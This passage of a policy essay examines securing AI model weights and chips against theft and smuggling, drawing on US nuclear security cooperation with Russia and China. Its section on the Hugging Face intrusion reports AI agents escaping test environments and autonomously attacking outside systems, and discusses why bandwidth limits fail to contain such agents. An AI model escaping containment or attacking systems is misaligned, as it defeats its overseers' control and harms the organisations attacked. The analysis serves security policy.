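| 1 megabit per second | about 93 days |

At the highest speed, a thief could copy the weights within minutes. At the lowest, copying would take three months and use the whole connection, leaving no capacity for legitimate work, and the thief would have to go unnoticed throughout. A model with two trillion parameters would take twice as long. Limiting the connection's speed gives weights some of the protection that metal gets from its bulk, but only if someone is watching the traffic and can cut it off.

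A limit of one megabit per second allows about 125,000 characters of plain text each second, which is ample for a research team reading its results but far too little for a public chatbot with hundreds of millions of users. RAND similarly lists constant online availability among the main constraints on isolating a commercial model. It also notes that most people who use the weights don't need to read the whole file, so a laboratory can give them an interface that answers requests without handing over the weights themselves. A sensible laboratory would put its tightest limits on unreleased models.

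Even with limits on network traffic, someone could carry the weights out on a drive, since one that fits in a coat pocket can hold a trillion bytes. A laboratory would still need searches, locked rooms and controls on who can enter them. The doors and access systems that the United States installed in Russia apply most directly here.

### How well laboratories guard their weights

RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. They sorted attackers into five groups by resources and skill, and described a set of protections to match each group. The resulting security levels, SL1 to SL5, are now the common way to describe how well a laboratory guards its weights.

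| Level | Attackers it is meant to stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and corrupt insiders |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state hacking agencies |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable of those agencies |

No laboratory publishes its security level, so the available assessments are outside estimates. In *Security*, an undated talk that the research group FAR.AI published, the speaker guessed that most leading laboratories were finishing SL2 and moving to SL3, with a few starting on parts of SL4. The 2026 essay *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts leading companies at roughly SL3. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* states that current best practice does not reach SL5. In May 2026, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues published a first version of the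 requirements for an SL5 data centre in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*.

SL3 covers criminal gangs and bribed employees, so it seems nearly sufficient for a programme aimed at third-party theft, but it may not remain so. The levels are defined by types of attacker, and attackers are improving. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo expects AI models themselves to strengthen adversaries who have few resources. A gang with a good enough model might soon work like a small intelligence agency, which would make a laboratory less secure even if its defences stayed the same.

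Companies don't always meet the standard they aim for either. In October 2026 American prosecutors charged an OpenAI engineer with hiding a recording device in an executive conference room, though the charge is unproven. The Indian Express' *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years* reports that some staff had complained about security since before ChatGPT launched in 2022, and had concluded that managers cared more about keeping pace with competitors. These employees were describing the kind of neglect that Sagan found in armed forces. OpenAI replied that it invests heavily in security, and one of the newspaper's sources said the company moved a quarter of its production engineers to security work in August.

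In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), the chief executive of Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, announced that it would delay training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, partly to improve the protection of its weights. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems and had set up highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay. He may extend it if progress by January is unsatisfactory, according to *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026). When a laboratory waits because its security is not good enough, as Anthropic did, a donor's help could bring the next model forward.

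### Reaching the same capability without theft

A laboratory could guard its weights perfectly and still see the same capability appear elsewhere. One route is distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on a large number of answers from a rival's. The developer doesn't need the rival's weights, because it can collect the answers through the same service that customers use. In September 2026 three American agencies (the NSA, the FBI and CISA) accused six companies based in China of distilling Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok on a large scale, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026).

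Research ideas can spread too. A model's architecture, the design developers build it from, is so small that RAND imagines an engineer memorizing it and leaving with it. Limiting data transfers to one megabit per second would not prevent that. A later RAND report on "algorithmic insights" finds these ideas harder to protect than weights because so many people know them, though it argues that companies could protect them much better than they do.

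The gap between American and Chinese models gives a rough idea of how long secrecy lasts. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* compares scores on dozens of tests and puts the best Chinese models about six and a half months behind the best American ones. Amodei estimates six to twelve months. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that the gap is six to seven months, and that it would be thirteen to fourteen if Chinese laboratories had been unable to follow American ones. The routes for following include distillation, espionage, borrowing proven methods and buying similar training data. On these figures, blocking every route at once might double the American lead, and guarding weights alone would add less.

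The lag matters for terrorists as well as for governments, because most leading Chinese developers have published their best models. An attacker who can wait half a year may therefore be able to download a model close to the one they would otherwise have had to steal. RAND sees no value in securing particular copies of a model once it is public. Some attackers already use published models. *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*, by Ding and Anderson, cites researchers at the security company CrowdStrike who found that hackers had used DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries.

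The six-month gap is an average across many kinds of tests, so the gap in one dangerous skill could be much wider or narrower. It also covers only released models, and unreleased ones could be further ahead. In July 2026 Anthropic argued that the most dangerous model may be one that a laboratory trains in secret and gives only to the Chinese military.

### Whether a few months matter

Guarding a model's weights for six months is worth the trouble if someone uses the time. Software companies can use it to fix flaws in their systems, and a few months' delay may be most of the protection available against cyberattacks. Anthropic kept its Mythos Preview model, which is unusually good at cyberattacks, out of general release and gave it to selected organisations for defensive work. According to Ding and Anderson, the Chinese company Z.ai warned organisations about weaknesses in their systems before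 it published the weights of GLM-5.3 in August. A thief who had taken either model early would have found the flaws before the people fixing them did.

Biological defenses take longer to put in place than software updates. *Closing the AI Security Gap* considers a sudden jump in dangerous biological capabilities plausible within six to twelve months, and warns that detection systems and countermeasures take longer to build. Six months' warning would mainly help governments that already had factories and stockpiles.

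David Sacks, formerly President Trump's adviser on AI, also argued that months matter, but for a different reason, which was to keep the American lead over China. He put that lead at six to nine months and concluded that every month counts. This reasoning weakens the case for a shared security programme. If months are that valuable, an American government will be slow to spend any of its security experts' time on Chinese laboratories.

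Guarding a model also becomes less valuable over time, unlike guarding uranium. Highly enriched uranium stays usable in a bomb indefinitely, so a fence built around it in 1996 was still protecting against the same danger in 2006. In the donor's test, L counts only what a thief could not get openly, so for a stolen model it starts large and shrinks towards zero as public models catch up. A secure data centre keeps its value for longer than any one model because it can house the next one. The donor is paying to delay terrorists' access to each new dangerous capability by some months.

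### China's release policy

The delay would be longer if Chinese companies stopped publishing their best models, and there have been reports since July 2026 that Beijing wants this. *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (Straits Times, 2026) described official meetings involving Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting overseas access and toughening penalties for stealing AI technology. Concern about American models such as Mythos was one of the reasons. On 17 July President Xi Jinping told a conference in Shanghai that China must encourage open source. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) pointed out that he also called for AI to be secure and controllable in that speech, and concluded that China had not yet decided.

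The government came closer to a decision on 16 October, when two ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to China's list of controlled exports. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) sets out the thresholds. A company would need a licence to export a model's weights if any of the following applied:

- its developer had used at least 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train it;
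- it had at least two trillion parameters;
- it ranked in the world's top ten on any of several measures, including overall performance and volume of use.

No released Chinese model is thought to have reached the training threshold by then, but four had passed two trillion parameters. The draft exempts technology that is already public, so companies have a reason to publish large models before the rules become final. *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) says the draft also leaves out access through websites and apps. Foreigners could keep using Chinese models, and presumably distilling them, without receiving the weights. In *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)*, Thorbecke interprets the proposal as Beijing showing that it can stop open releases, though it has no plan to do so now.

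Some companies have already changed what they release. Ding and Anderson report that Alibaba launched the latest version of its flagship Qwen series without weights, while Tencent and Moonshot reduced the offensive cyber abilities of their new models. On 3 December DeepSeek, the company that did most to make Chinese open models famous, published a policy for deciding case by case. Liu (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, explains its three tiers:

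- **L1:** the model is weaker than the strongest open-weight model in the relevant area. DeepSeek may publish it after ordinary safety checks.
- **L2:** the model matches or beats the strongest open-weight model but falls short of the best closed ones. It needs further risk analysis, safeguards and the approval of an ethics committee.
- **L3:** the model matches or beats the best closed models. DeepSeek will publish it only if tests show a sufficient margin of safety.

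DeepSeek will test models with the protections of its online service switched off, since people who download the weights don't get those protections. Like L in the donor's test, the tiers measure danger against what anyone can already download. Once any company publishes a stronger model, the bar for everyone's next release therefore drops permanently.

Reports that China is closing its models are therefore right about Alibaba's flagship but premature about the rest. Exame's *IA chinesa pode barrar o download de suas tecnologias mais avançadas* (2026) stresses that DeepSeek has closed no particular model, and the company says it remains committed to open weights. But the default is shifting away from open release. Helping a Chinese laboratory guard a model made little sense in 2025, when the laboratory was about to give the model away, but it does make sense for a closed Qwen model or a DeepSeek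 model that fails the L3 test.

Export licensing rules govern what a company may send abroad, but they don't protect a model's weights from theft. For that, China would need the same network limits and locked rooms as everyone else. It may not want American engineers to install these protections, because it would be guarding its models largely against foreigners, with Americans among its main concerns.

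### The Hugging Face intrusion

Russian uranium had to be protected from thieves, but it could not leave on its own. In July 2026, AI agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out tasks in many steps, did something close to that. On 16 July Hugging Face, which runs a website for sharing AI models, announced that it had detected an autonomous cyberattack on its systems. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) recount in *AISN #78* that OpenAI disclosed days later that its own models were responsible. The models had escaped from the company's internal testing without being stolen.

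Other models from both American and Chinese laboratories have escaped test environments. Anthropic reported that its models had escaped testing and attacked outside companies. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, broke out of a test environment at the British government's AI Security Institute but did not attack anyone.

Security against theft would not necessarily have helped, because an agent can act without moving its weights. It can stay on the laboratory's servers and send instructions out over the network. At one megabit per second, sending out a trillion-parameter model takes 93 days, while sending a thousand-character instruction takes less than a hundredth of a second. A laboratory that wants to contain its agents therefore has to control what they can connect to as well as how much they can send. The guards in Russia did not face this problem, because they had to watch for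 dishonest colleagues but the uranium could not act on its own.

The clean-up showed that restricting access to capable models can hinder defenders. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that Hugging Face used open-weight models to investigate the intrusion, after the safeguards on closed models such as Claude Opus misclassified the work as an attack and blocked it. If both countries restrict their best models, they will need a quick way to give defenders access.

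For a donor, the intrusion strengthens the premise of shared harm, because a Chinese model could hurt the United States, or an American one China, without anyone having stolen it. Each government therefore has a reason to want its rival to contain its models, even if it has no interest in helping the rival keep out spies. Although Hugging Face and OpenAI are both American companies, it took days for the public to learn whose agents had carried out the attack. If the agents had come from a Chinese laboratory, the US government would have spent those days deciding whether China had attacked an American company on purpose.

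## Chips and data centres: the assets that can be counted

Stolen weights and escaped agents both need chips to run on. Chips are physical objects that go missing when someone takes them, so compute is the closest AI counterpart to fissile material. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, argues that training a leading model takes such large, visible and expensive sites that regulators could concentrate on five to ten of the world's biggest companies. He also notes that the dual-use goods nuclear exporting countries control each have between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in making AI chips have only one to three. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC made over 90 per cent of the world's advanced semiconductors in 2023.

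Having few suppliers makes it easier to start counting chips, but those suppliers still have to know who is buying. CSIS reports that the Chinese company Huawei allegedly used front companies to obtain more than 2 million chips from TSMC.

Belfield assumes that the best models will keep needing more compute. He accepts that his case weakens if developers find much more efficient methods or learn to spread training over many small sites. Physics fixes the minimum amount of plutonium in a bomb, but the number of chips needed for a model of a given ability tends to fall.

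American policy already leans towards controlling chips rather than model weights. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), a Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 tightened controls on chip exports and dropped a control on exporting the weights of advanced models. The government had already said it would not enforce the control on weights.

### A year's accounts for a data centre

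The same material-balance equation works for chips, and because they are whole items, a careful count should balance exactly. The figures here are invented.

| | Chips |
|---|---|
| In the building on 1 January | 50,000 |
| Delivered during the year | + 12,000 |
| Retired and destroyed | − 3,000 |
| Moved to other sites | − 4,000 |
| Expected on 31 December | 55,000 |
| Found on inspection | 53,800 |
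| Unaccounted for | 1,200 |

The shortfall means that either the records are wrong or chips have gone missing, but it doesn't show which. Staff may have returned faulty chips to the manufacturer without recording it, or moved 5,200 chips to the other sites instead of 4,000. Inspectors could test the second explanation by checking the other sites' records. If those show only 4,000 arrivals, theft becomes more likely, but the inspectors still won't know who has the chips.

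They would also struggle to say how much a loss of 1,200 chips matters, because chips have no equivalent of the 8 kilograms of plutonium that count as a significant quantity. The H100, a leading chip from the American designer Nvidia, could plausibly perform 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second. At that rate, the missing chips would need more than six years to perform 10²⁶ operations, the training threshold in China's draft export rules, while 100,000 chips would need about a month. The thief could not train a leading model with 1,200 chips in any useful time, but could run a stolen one for many users.

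A real shortfall has proved just as hard to interpret. *Diversion and resale* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, cites reporting that Megaspeed, a Singaporean company that rents out computing power, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips since 2023, while Nvidia catalogued the equivalent of about 86,000 at its sites. Epoch AI considers it possible that none of the missing 50,000 reached China. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes* reports that Malaysia's prime minister said there was no evidence that Megaspeed's hardware had left his country, and that the company hired an American law firm to make an inventory. The US Commerce Department nevertheless put Megaspeed on its trade blacklist in November 2026.

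A count can also mislead when nothing appears to be missing. According to an investigation that Gregory Allen cited in written testimony to a House committee, smugglers who were warned of an inspection copied the serial numbers of servers already in China and attached them to other equipment.

Genuine serial numbers are more useful. The Taiwanese company Gigabyte used them to trace servers in a Shanghai data centre to shipments it had sent to a Malaysian customer in late 2025, according to Hospodářské noviny's *Tchajwanci vystopovali čipy od Nvidie v datovém centru v Šanghaji*. A Chinese company had pledged one Gigabyte system as security for a loan of 96 million yuan, and the pledge appeared in a public database. Gigabyte said it did not know how the servers had reached Shanghai.

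### Registries and location checks

A chip registry would record every chip's identity, owner and location. Belfield proposes starting with a unique identifier for each advanced chip, then adding a chain of custody with random audits, and eventually security features on the chip itself. American chip companies often don't know where their products end up. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, recommends in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) that exporters notify the Commerce Department whenever a controlled chip crosses a border or changes owner. It counted just six American export control officers for all of East, South and Southeast Asia, so most checks would have to happen remotely.

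The leading remote method measures how long a chip takes to answer a signal. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* explains that satellite positioning is too easy to fake and often doesn't work inside a data centre. Instead, a "landmark" server at a known location sends the chip a message, and the chip replies with a cryptographic proof of its identity. No signal travels faster than light, so the chip's distance d from the server has an upper limit:

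d ≤ c × t / 2

The chip can be at most ct/2 away, where c is the speed of light, about 300 kilometres per millisecond, and t is the time between sending the message and receiving the reply. If a server in Singapore gets an answer from a chip in Malaysia after 4 milliseconds, the chip is at most 600 kilometres away. A reply from Shanghai, about 3,800 kilometres away, would take at least 25 milliseconds. A smuggler can delay the reply, but that only makes the chip look more distant. To make it look closer, he would have to extract the chip's secret key and put it in a decoy near the server.

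AI Frontiers reports that fewer than 500 landmarks could cover the world with good accuracy, and that Nvidia could add location verification by updating its chips' built-in software (firmware). Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act* puts the median accuracy at about 60 miles, and Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate of about 20 miles at best. Either is accurate enough to tell Malaysia from China, but not to show that someone had carried a chip to a warehouse across town, so inspectors would still need to visit.

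### The Chip Security Act

Congress is close to making such checks compulsory. Members introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised version 42 to 0 on 26 March 2026. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) lists on-site audits, legal attestations and location trackers among the possible requirements. The office expects the Commerce Department to need ten more staff, at a cost of $12 million by 2031.

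The committee's version gives the department up to a year to require a mechanism on exported chips and lets the department choose the mechanism. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), a blogger who disclaims any legal expertise, objects that the bill's audits are "periodic". Rehman points out that nuclear inspectors arrive at random or at short notice because site operators who know the date can move the evidence.

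On 3 December 2026 Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval that congressional leaders needed to attach the Act to the annual defence bill. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that the text had changed little. The Act was not yet law, but Congress has passed the defence bill every year for half a century.

On 30 November, Nvidia announced that specialised cloud companies outside the United States would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software to verify where their chips are. It gave no start date. An industry group to which Nvidia belongs had earlier called chip tracking untested and possibly infeasible. The software monitors more than 100,000 chips, according to *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026). That is a small share of the world's stock, which Epoch AI's figures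 put at roughly 22 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025.

### Where the figure of 140,000 comes from

Supporters of the Chip Security Act often cite the number of chips smuggled into China in 2024. *Center for AI Safety Action Fund Endorses the Chip Security Act* puts it at "an estimated 140,000", with no range. The figure is the median of a statistical model in the CNAS study, which gives a possible range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Epoch AI gives the model's 90 per cent interval as 20,000 to 800,000.

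CNAS researchers simulated two smuggling routes. In one, shell companies buy small lots from resellers and send them on. In the other, smugglers set up real cloud companies as fronts, order in bulk and divert part of each order. The researchers based their inputs on press investigations where they could, and warned readers not to treat the result as a total of confirmed cases. They also found 132 listings on Chinese websites that implied a stock of about 100,000 H100s, but called those data patchy and probably unreliable. In 2023 the same researchers had given even odds that smugglers would move more than 12,500 chips in 2024.

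Epoch AI's later estimate covers all chips smuggled up to the end of 2025. Its median is 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90 per cent interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The interval is wide mainly because nobody knows what share of smuggling is detected, and the model uses a range of 10 to 80 per cent. The people making these estimates of missing chips have had no access to inventory records. A registry with location checks would narrow the estimates a great deal, because it would list the particular chips that had stopped responding to the checks.

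All of these figures count chips that reached China. The United States tracks chips mainly to catch China obtaining them, so a programme shared by the two countries would have to target someone else.

### Chips that both sides want

CTR mostly removed or locked up things their owners no longer wanted, whereas chips in a data centre are in use every day. Inspectors can seal a container of plutonium and check the seal a year later, but that wouldn't work for a server that technicians keep opening for repairs. Buying the chips, as the United States bought Kazakhstan's uranium, would be expensive even if China agreed to sell. CNAS describes a smuggling order of 2,400 H100s for $120 million, and at that price 100,000 would cost $5 billion.

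Chips also age quickly. Since 2023 Nvidia has moved from the H100's generation to Blackwell and then to Vera Rubin, so a programme that took twelve years to build a store, as at Mayak, would end up with a store of outdated chips. But retired chips still work, and a buyer who can't get new ones may want them. An inspector should therefore trust the entry for 3,000 chips "retired and destroyed" less than any other in the data centre's accounts.

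Inspectors can measure how far uranium has been enriched, which gives them some evidence of its purpose. They can't inspect a chip in the same way, because the same chip can be used to design a vaccine or help plan a cyberattack. Belfield describes a proposal to send cryptographic challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that fails to answer in time may be busy with an unreported training run, but the auditor can't tell from the test what work it is doing.

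A chip's location also doesn't show who is using it. A Chinese developer, or a criminal using a false name, can rent a chip in Malaysia over the internet. The American rule of November 2026 tries to stop Chinese companies from doing this by requiring a licence to supply chips to data centres that rent those companies large amounts of computing power. To enforce the rule, the authorities need a data centre's customer records as well as its inventory.

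### Guarding what the donor wants to withhold

The United States disputes China's right to many of the chips in its data centres, whereas it never disputed Russia's ownership of its warheads. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame et al., 2026) reports that the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by May 2026, but none had shipped by then, and Nvidia has since halted deliveries of its H200. The defence bill that is due to carry the Chip Security Act would also ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months.

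An American auditor in a Chinese data centre might find evidence of crime. If Epoch AI's median estimate is right, smuggled chips supply roughly a third of China's compute. Reselling them is legal in China, so a chip listed as stolen in American records may appear in Chinese records as an ordinary purchase. No Chinese company would admit auditors on those terms. The two governments could start the inventory with whatever chips were in the building on the first day and agree not to ask how they got there, but Congress would see that as an amnesty for smugglers.

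Denial also makes American tracking less useful over time. By CNAS's count, only two of 22 notable models developed solely in China by 2025 used Chinese chips, so a registry of American chips would have covered most of the country's important training. But buyers that the embargo pushes towards Huawei move to chips that an American registry doesn't cover.

Belfield would reward countries that accept inspection by letting them import chips. This is closer to the bargain behind CTR, in which the recipient got something it wanted in return for access. Current American policy gives China no such incentive to accept inspection.

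### The back-door objection

In July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain alleged risks of back doors (hidden ways into a system) in the H20, a chip the company had designed for the Chinese market. The regulator pointed to American lawmakers' calls for tracking features and to claims that Nvidia chips could be located and shut down remotely. Russian officials had been similarly suspicious of American equipment for their nuclear sites.

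Nvidia denied it, and said its chips should contain "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* replies that the Act "explicitly forbids" such mechanisms, but the wording it quotes only bars anyone from construing the Act as requiring a mechanism that hinders the chip's function, "such as a kill switch". Nvidia could still install one, and another law could still require it.

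The more convincing answers are technical. A timed reply discloses little beyond the chip's identity and rough location. According to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026), Fleet Intelligence's software only reads data from the server and is open source, so a customer's engineers can inspect the code. But the data go to a cloud service that Nvidia runs, and the US government could secretly order Nvidia to change its firmware. China could therefore reasonably refuse the tracking even if it accepted that today's version is harmless.

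### Who counts as a third party

If each country tracked its own chips with its own technology and kept its own records, the back-door problem would largely disappear. The two countries could then warn each other when a large batch went missing. Such a system could detect bulk diversion, though it would not show what anyone was computing. CNAS cites a case in which nearly 9,000 AI chips worth $300 million reached Russia through an Indian pharmaceutical company within six months. A working registry should detect a loss of that size.

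Washington regards Russia as a third party that must not have these chips, but Beijing may not. The two governments would more easily agree to keep chips from terrorists and criminal gangs, who need far fewer. A trillion-parameter model takes up about a terabyte, and an H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so two eight-chip servers could hold it. Epoch AI's list of smuggling cases includes a student with six chips. A data centre with 55,000 chips could lose track of sixteen through a clerical error, and a gang that couldn't steal that many could probably rent them. Counting chips offers little protection against such small groups, so the model's owner has to guard its weights.

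## What the Soviet collapse supplied, and what happened with a rival that was not collapsing

The owner of a model may not want a rival's help in guarding its weights. Russia accepted American help in 1992, in the turmoil after the Soviet collapse. China dealt with the same American laboratories that decade, but from a much stronger position. In *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation*, Siegfried Hecker (2026) recalls that he expected similar turmoil in China's nuclear complex and did not find it. Hecker knows the work with both countries well because he directed the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory from 1986 to 1997, but he is hardly neutral, since he championed that work.

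### What Russia's weakness made possible

The collapse left Russia with little money, visibly weak security, surplus weapons that treaties required it to destroy, unpaid scientists, and leaders willing to let foreigners in. Only the weak security has much of a counterpart in American or Chinese AI in 2026.

Even that counterpart is partial. Outside estimates suggest that leading AI laboratories could not stop a capable state agency, but most of the public evidence of lapses concerns American companies, and much less is known about lapses at Chinese laboratories. A donor who relied on public evidence alone would start with the American companies.

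AI has no equivalent of the surplus weapons, because no treaty requires the United States or China to delete a model or scrap a data centre.

AI researchers are in almost the opposite position to Russia's weapons scientists after the Soviet collapse. The Moscow science centre's grants came to less than $12,000 for each weapons scientist it supported, over the life of the programme. That was a useful sum for a physicist who had gone three months without pay. Leading American AI companies pay many of their researchers more than that in a month. AI researchers are more likely to take their knowledge elsewhere for a better job than because of poverty, and a foreign government that offered grants to Chinese AI engineers would look like an intelligence service recruiting them.

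Yeltsin's willingness to open secret cities has no counterpart either. Neither Washington nor Beijing has shown any sign of letting the other's engineers into its AI laboratories. Of the missing conditions, this one could change fastest because it depends on the decisions of a few people, who could agree to visits at a summit but could not create the financial need that AI companies lack.

### How far a donor's money would go

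CTR cost about $1.65 billion in the 2013 fiscal year. That would buy about 33,000 H100 chips at $50,000 each, the price in CNAS's smuggling example.

At the same price, the 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled into China, by Epoch AI's median estimate, would have cost $33 billion, or twenty times CTR's yearly budget. By that estimate, most of China's AI chips were not smuggled, and laboratories have other costs besides chips. The comparison is rough because the smuggling took several years and newer chips cost less for the same performance. But even at a third of the price, the smuggled chips would have cost more than six years of CTR funding at its 2013 level.

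Security costs much less than chips, so a few hundred million dollars could pay for many secure rooms and careful staff. But a Chinese laboratory, or the Chinese government, could find that money itself. In the 1990s, American officials could ask for access in return for equipment that Russia had no other way to buy. A rich company would probably refuse the same offer rather than let foreign auditors see its servers.

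Chinese AI laboratories may spend too little on preventing harm to other people, but the Chinese government can correct this with subsidies or regulation. A foreign donor would therefore need to offer something that money cannot easily buy, such as experience or warnings. China asked for the American nuclear laboratories' experience well before the Soviet Union fell.

### Visits to Chinese weapons sites

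In the early 1980s Harold Agnew, a former director of Los Alamos, became the first Westerner to visit Lop Nur, China's nuclear test site. He walked through the tunnels and brought back rock samples for Los Alamos to analyse. China also asked him for help with permissive action links, the locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. US Energy Department officials refused, saying the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty did not allow it. Agnew thought this very short-sighted. By 1994 his former colleagues suspected that China might have got help with the locks from Russia instead.

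Yang Fujia, a physicist at Fudan University in Shanghai, had arranged Agnew's visit. He then invited John Hopkins, who led the nuclear weapons programme at Los Alamos. China's suppression of the Tiananmen Square protests in 1989 delayed the trip, but Hopkins and four companions reached Lop Nur in June 1990 and also toured several sites of the China Academy of Engineering Physics, which designs the country's warheads. Hecker writes that his hosts knew that only Hopkins and his wife were full weapons scientists and that the other three had links to American intelligence analysis.

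China took a real risk by admitting American visitors. Yanliang Pan reports in a history of the exchanges for *The Foreign Service Journal* that American scientists and intelligence staff eventually saw nearly all of China's nuclear weapons facilities. What they learned about the rock and the depth of the test tunnels later helped the United States estimate the power of Chinese weapons more precisely. The United States was less open, and in February 1994 the Energy Department refused a Chinese delegation's request to see the Nevada Test Site in return for the visit to Lop Nur.

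Hecker first went to China the following month. At the China Institute of Atomic Energy, a civilian research centre in Beijing, he found nuclear safety and security practices "lax or non-existent". He and his colleagues also concluded that Chinese warheads apparently lacked one-point safety, a design feature that prevents a significant nuclear explosion if the conventional explosive accidentally goes off at a single point. China had a functioning state and a growing economy, but years of isolation had left its nuclear scientists without much of their American counterparts' expertise. A rival can therefore need help with security even when it is not collapsing.

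China was also still building up its arsenal. On 7 October 1994, during the week Hecker's team spent at the weapons academy's base in Mianyang, the academy tested a nuclear device at Lop Nur. Hecker learned of the test only later. He cites research by Hui Zhang of Harvard, which found that the test proved the principles of a more advanced warhead that would later let China put several warheads on one missile. American officials considering an exchange on AI security would face a similar problem, since the Chinese laboratory would be training its next model while their experts were visiting.

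### What the two sides exchanged

In July 1994 the State Department approved a programme of lab-to-lab cooperation, in which American and Chinese weapons laboratories would work together directly on technical projects. Nancy Prindle, who managed the China projects at Sandia National Laboratories, warns against confusing it with the Russian programme in *The U.S.-China Lab-to-Lab Technical Exchange Program* (1998). She describes a much smaller budget and a rule of reciprocity under which each side contributed its own share and the United States sent China no money.

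The Chinese scientists mainly wanted to do physics. In October 1994 they gave Hecker a list of eight possible topics, including lasers, shock waves and particle accelerators, only one of which concerned safeguarding nuclear material. They also said they were interested in making weapons safer. The State Department kept the early work to non-proliferation and nuclear safeguards, and officials from six American agencies supervised it.

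The United States was thus offering help in an area where few people at the weapons academy worked. Hu Side, who had led the academy in the 1990s, told Hecker in 2004 that only about 100 of its 20,000 employees dealt with protecting and accounting for nuclear material. Chinese AI researchers might likewise be more curious about how American companies train their models than about how they secure them.

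The main joint project was a week-long demonstration at the Institute of Atomic Energy in June 1998. It showed Chinese officials how to protect, control and account for nuclear material in a vault-like room. According to Prindle, China provided the building, the nuclear material and instruments that measure the material without altering it. The American laboratories brought intrusion sensors, a computer to control entry and display alarms, and accounting software. These ordinary protective methods were far simpler to share than the coded locks China had asked for.

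Nearly four years passed between the State Department's approval and that week in June. The two sides formed steering groups, held workshops to find common topics, and began joint projects only in 1997. Part of the delay came from having to explain basic terms and institutions. At a workshop on export controls in August 1997, some of the Chinese questions showed that participants did not understand the commitments required of members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which coordinates nuclear export rules among countries. Eighteen scientists had travelled 28 hours from Mianyang to attend. Afterwards, one of the academy's representatives said they now had a clear picture of how American laboratories and government worked together.

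Some proposals failed because of secrecy. The Americans suggested that the two countries jointly analyse vibrations from mining so that monitors would not mistake them for nuclear tests. The Chinese institute that had run the country's nuclear tests declined because it feared the data might reveal the power of past explosions. The weapons academy said the work was outside its scope.

### The Cox Report

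The programme ended because of a spy scandal that began outside it. In 1995 an informant walked into a CIA office in Taiwan with evidence that China had detailed information about the W-88, an American submarine missile warhead. Investigators suspected that the information had come from the Energy Department's laboratories. In 1998 a House committee under Christopher Cox, a California Republican, began investigating exports of missile and space technology, and in October it added the laboratories to its inquiry. Its classified report of 3 January 1999 concluded that China had stolen design information on the most advanced American warheads. According to Nextgov's *U.S.-China Nuclear Security Exchanges Hampered by Lingering Suspicions* (2014), the committee alleged that China was using the scientific exchanges to steal secrets.

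In March *The New York Times* reported on a suspected breach at Los Alamos, and two days later the government announced that it had fired Wen Ho Lee, a scientist there. Prosecutors never charged him with espionage. He eventually pleaded guilty to one count of mishandling restricted information, though Hecker thinks this understates how serious Lee's security violations were.

Hecker also writes that nobody has proved the sensational claims of Chinese espionage at his old laboratory, which is a narrower claim than that China did not spy. A panel under Admiral David Jeremiah, which reviewed the evidence for the CIA director in April 1999, found that China had obtained classified warhead information by espionage and that this had probably sped up its weapons work. The panel thought China had more likely used the information to guide its own designs than to copy American ones. It also recommended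 a separate assessment of the laboratory contacts, because they might have value for safety and weapons control.

Neither government took that advice. China broke off contact with the American weapons laboratories for several years, while Congress and American agencies strongly discouraged American scientists from renewing it. RAND concludes from the Cold War history of permissive action links that past engagement between experts can be critical to later cooperation. The Chinese case supports this only in part, because sixteen years of visits and friendships made the programme possible but did not protect it once it became a political issue in Washington.

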